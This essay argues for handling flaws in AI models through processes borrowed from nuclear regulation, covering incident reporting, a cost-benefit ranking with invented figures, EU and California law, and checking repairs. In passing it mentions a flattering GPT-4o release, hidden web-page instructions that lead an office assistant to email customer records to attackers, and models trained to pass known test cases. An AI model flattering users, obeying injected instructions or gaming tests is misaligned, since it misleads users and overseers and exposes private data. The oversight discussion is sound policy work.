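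People who notice a flaw may not know whom to tell. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European survey in which 81 per cent of consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and only 10 per cent told the government. An AI user would probably complain to the company that runs the chatbot, which would have to pass the complaint on to the model's developer.

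The EU has a reporting channel for companies that build on another firm's model and an anonymous one for insiders, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The first is for suspected breaches of the Act, so a company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model whose developer has broken no rule has no obvious official channel for reporting it. In California, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

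The largest gap is in recording near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording them in AI. Aviation has a good system, run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. It collects confidential reports and has received more than two million since 1975. American railways copied this system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. A similar system for AI might also attract few developers, since they compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

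### Finding the shared cause

Reports from forty products can look unrelated even if the products all use the same model version. A useful report would therefore name the version, the filter and any outside firm that tested the model. Investigators could then group the reports before looking for the cause.

Independent databases have started grouping related AI incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defines a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links new reports to known incidents by similarity of meaning. However, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that these databases lack the specialist investigators that aviation has. The databases can show that two reports are similar, but someone with access to the model must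 establish why.

The AI Office can obtain that access. But in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that although companies had reported incidents, the Commission had no overall view of them. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing.

### Ranking an invented flaw

There is no agreed way to analyse AI incidents or compare them over time, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The NRC's old ratio of cost to radiation dose averted can be adapted as follows:

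R = C / (N × F × T × H)

Suppose that an AI office assistant occasionally emails customers' records to the wrong person. All these numbers are invented for illustration:

- N, the number of deployments with the flaw, is 20,000.
- F, the number of harmful events that a repair would prevent, is 0.01 per deployment-year, or one per century in each deployment.
- T, the remaining life of the model version, is half a year.
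- H, the average harm per event, is $30,000.
- C, the cost of the repair, is $4.6 million. The developer spends $600,000 on retraining and testing the model, and each deployer spends $200 on checking the new version.

The repair would prevent:

20,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 100 events

100 × $30,000 = $3 million of harm

R is therefore about 1.5, so the repair costs about $1.50 for every dollar of harm it prevents. If the developer counted only its own costs, R would be 0.2 and the repair would appear well worth its cost.

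The result depends heavily on T, which should be the expected life of the flaw rather than of the model version. Reactors had decades left to run, while a model version may have months, so using the version's life makes any repair look like poor value. Developers often build a new version from an old one, and the flaw may survive. If it would otherwise persist in equally popular successors for three years in total, the repair would prevent 600 events and R would fall to about 0.26.

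A cheap interim measure also changes the ranking. Suppose a filter costs $150,000 and stops 80 of the 100 events. Its ratio is about 0.06, which is excellent. The full repair would then prevent only the remaining 20 events, and the repair's ratio would rise to 7.7. A developer that relied on the ratio alone would install the filter and leave the flaw in the weights.

### Where the ratio fails

When someone first reports a flaw, F is usually a guess, but evidence can accumulate quickly across many deployments. If no harmful event occurs in 300 deployment-years, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the frequency is below 0.01. The 20,000 deployments would accumulate this much experience in under six days, whereas 94 reactors would need more than three years. This assumes that the deployments are alike and that someone notices every event. If deployers notice only one event in ten,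 they will underestimate the frequency tenfold.

A deployment is also a crude unit, because a bank's chatbot may handle a million times as many requests as a hobbyist's. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the related question of how to count an incident when the harm from one model is spread across many deployments.

Deliberate exploitation is a more basic problem. Attackers can trigger a flaw in an AI model more often once they learn how, whereas a crack in a pipe does not grow faster because someone has read about it. If attackers learned how to make the office assistant send them records, F might rise from 0.01 to 1. The flaw would then cause 10,000 events and $300 million of harm in six months, and R would fall to about 0.015. Past experience is a poor guide to the frequency because it depends on what attackers know and want. It would be safer to give flaws that people can exploit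 the highest reasonable rank, as the NRC does in cases of serious doubt.

The ratio also does not account for timing. Suppose the only risk is a 1 in 200 chance that hidden instructions on a popular web page will trigger the flaw in all 20,000 deployments on the same day. The expected number of events is still 100, so R is still 1.5. But the harm would be either nothing or $600 million in a day, and the affected companies would all need help at once. Copies of a model can fail together, which reactors with the same defect rarely do. An AI ranking therefore needs a separate limit on how many deployments could fail at once, and a flaw that exceeds it should rank high whatever its ratio.

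### Telling the deployers

The NRC can write to every licensee because it knows who they are. No one has a list of everyone who uses a given AI model, especially if people have downloaded its weights. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain information to companies that build on those models, and developers might be able to send warnings the same way.

In California, a company that uses a flawed model may never see the report about it. Developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and nobody can obtain them through a public records request, according to CalMatters (2025). The state can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing trade secrets. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the state can also share them with the federal government. The state will publish its first report on these incidents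 in 2027, but deployers need a warning within days.

Voluntary sharing could be faster. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers share information about incidents and named the nuclear industry as one with more experience of this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to others in the industry as well as to government and civil society. When Anthropic told the testing firm Irregular about its faulty tests in July 2026, the warning reached OpenAI, Meta and Google within days. But this depended on Irregular knowing all its customers and choosing to tell them. An association of AI developers, like the reactor companies' owners groups, could make such warnings routine.

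### Demanding answers

The European Commission's nearest equivalent to a 50.54(f) letter is the formal request for information. It sent its first requests under the AI Act on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

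A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, which of these had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen acknowledged that other companies had also had incidents. The NRC would normally have asked such questions of every licensee that might have the same defect. The European Commission has good reason to do the same, since at least four developers had used the same faulty test arrangements.

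### Restricting and repairing the model

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a model's developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The article uses the word "request", but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a power to require action.

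Withdrawal would rarely need to be the first step. A developer or deployer could switch off the office assistant's access to email, have a person approve each message, add a filter or return to an earlier version. Most of these measures are better than an hourly fire watch because they work continuously and do not depend on someone's attention. Human approval does depend on it, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless emails may stop reading them. Each measure should have an end date. The NRC did not set such dates for Thermo-Lag repairs until 1998, after years of fire watches.

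For the permanent repair, Ortega would let an agency investigate the cause and then require all relevant developers to change their safety procedures. In his example, an attacker gets past one company's filter. The agency studies how the attack worked, creates similar attacks and requires developers to test their own models against them before release. This requirement resembles an NRC order to a whole class of reactors. It would also address flaws that different companies' models share, which would remain in the other models if one developer repaired only its own.

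### Checking the repair

Thermo-Lag showed the danger of relying on a manufacturer's own test reports. For AI, the European Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code, according to Lawfare. It is also building secure test environments to check advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Developers of very capable models must already use outside testers, but those testers are not always independent of one another, as Irregular's faulty tests showed.

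The checker should keep some test cases secret, because a developer who has seen a test case can train a model to pass it. The checker must also find out which deployments have received the repair. This is easier than inspecting reactors if the developer runs the model, because the developer's records show which version each customer uses.

### Objections to the transfer

AI would still need such a process even though a developer can repair every copy of a model on its servers at once. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while the NRC took decades to deal with sump strainers. This difference is a good reason to replace the NRC's long schedules with deadlines of days or weeks. But developers can't repair a flaw until someone recognises it, and the faulty security tests went unnoticed for about three months. Customers using versions that do not update automatically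 and people with downloaded weights would also still need a notice and their own repair.

A repair can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally, as the GPT-4o update did. Nuclear repairs had side effects too. For example, larger strainers let more fibre into the core. Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to correct within the model than many security flaws are to patch. Developers should treat every repair as a new version, test it for old and new faults, release it to a few users first and keep the previous version available. Testing and gradual release take time, so interim restrictions matter even when a new version could be ready quickly.

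Many AI flaws are harder to handle because they have no clear boundary. The NRC accepts only issues that are "well defined, discrete and technical", whereas a model may flatter users slightly too much in some conversations and not in others. But cracks also vary by degree, and the NRC set a voltage limit for repairing cracked steam generator tubes. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum failure rate on a fixed type of test. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. The result would hold only for the type of situation tested. Some flaws will be too vague even for this, and a process modelled on the NRC's would miss them.

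Publishing a notice may also help attackers. Wei and Heim warn that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks, although they consider sharing information about safety hazards critical to learning. A regulator could first tell deployers which protective step to take, and publish the attack method only after most had taken it. The NRC already separates its security advisories from ordinary notices. But a secret sent to 20,000 deployers will probably leak, and a warning about downloaded weights has to be public to reach everyone who has them. In those cases, the notice should describe the protective step and omit the method, even though this makes the warning harder for outsiders to check.

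The last objection is that a 50.54(f) letter works because the NRC can suspend the plant's licence, while AI developers generally have no licence to lose. In the EU, the threat of fines and of withdrawal from a large market puts much of the same pressure on developers. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complied could hurt more than a fine.

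The objection is stronger in the United States. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations of SB 53, according to a copy of the bill from the law firm Sidley, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear what consequences follow from an incident report. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for requiring government approval of the most advanced models, which would give a regulator an approval to suspend. A narrower law could let an agency demand answers and order temporary restrictions without approving every model in advance. Neither approach would recover weights that people had already downloaded, so any check on a model with public weights has to come before its release.
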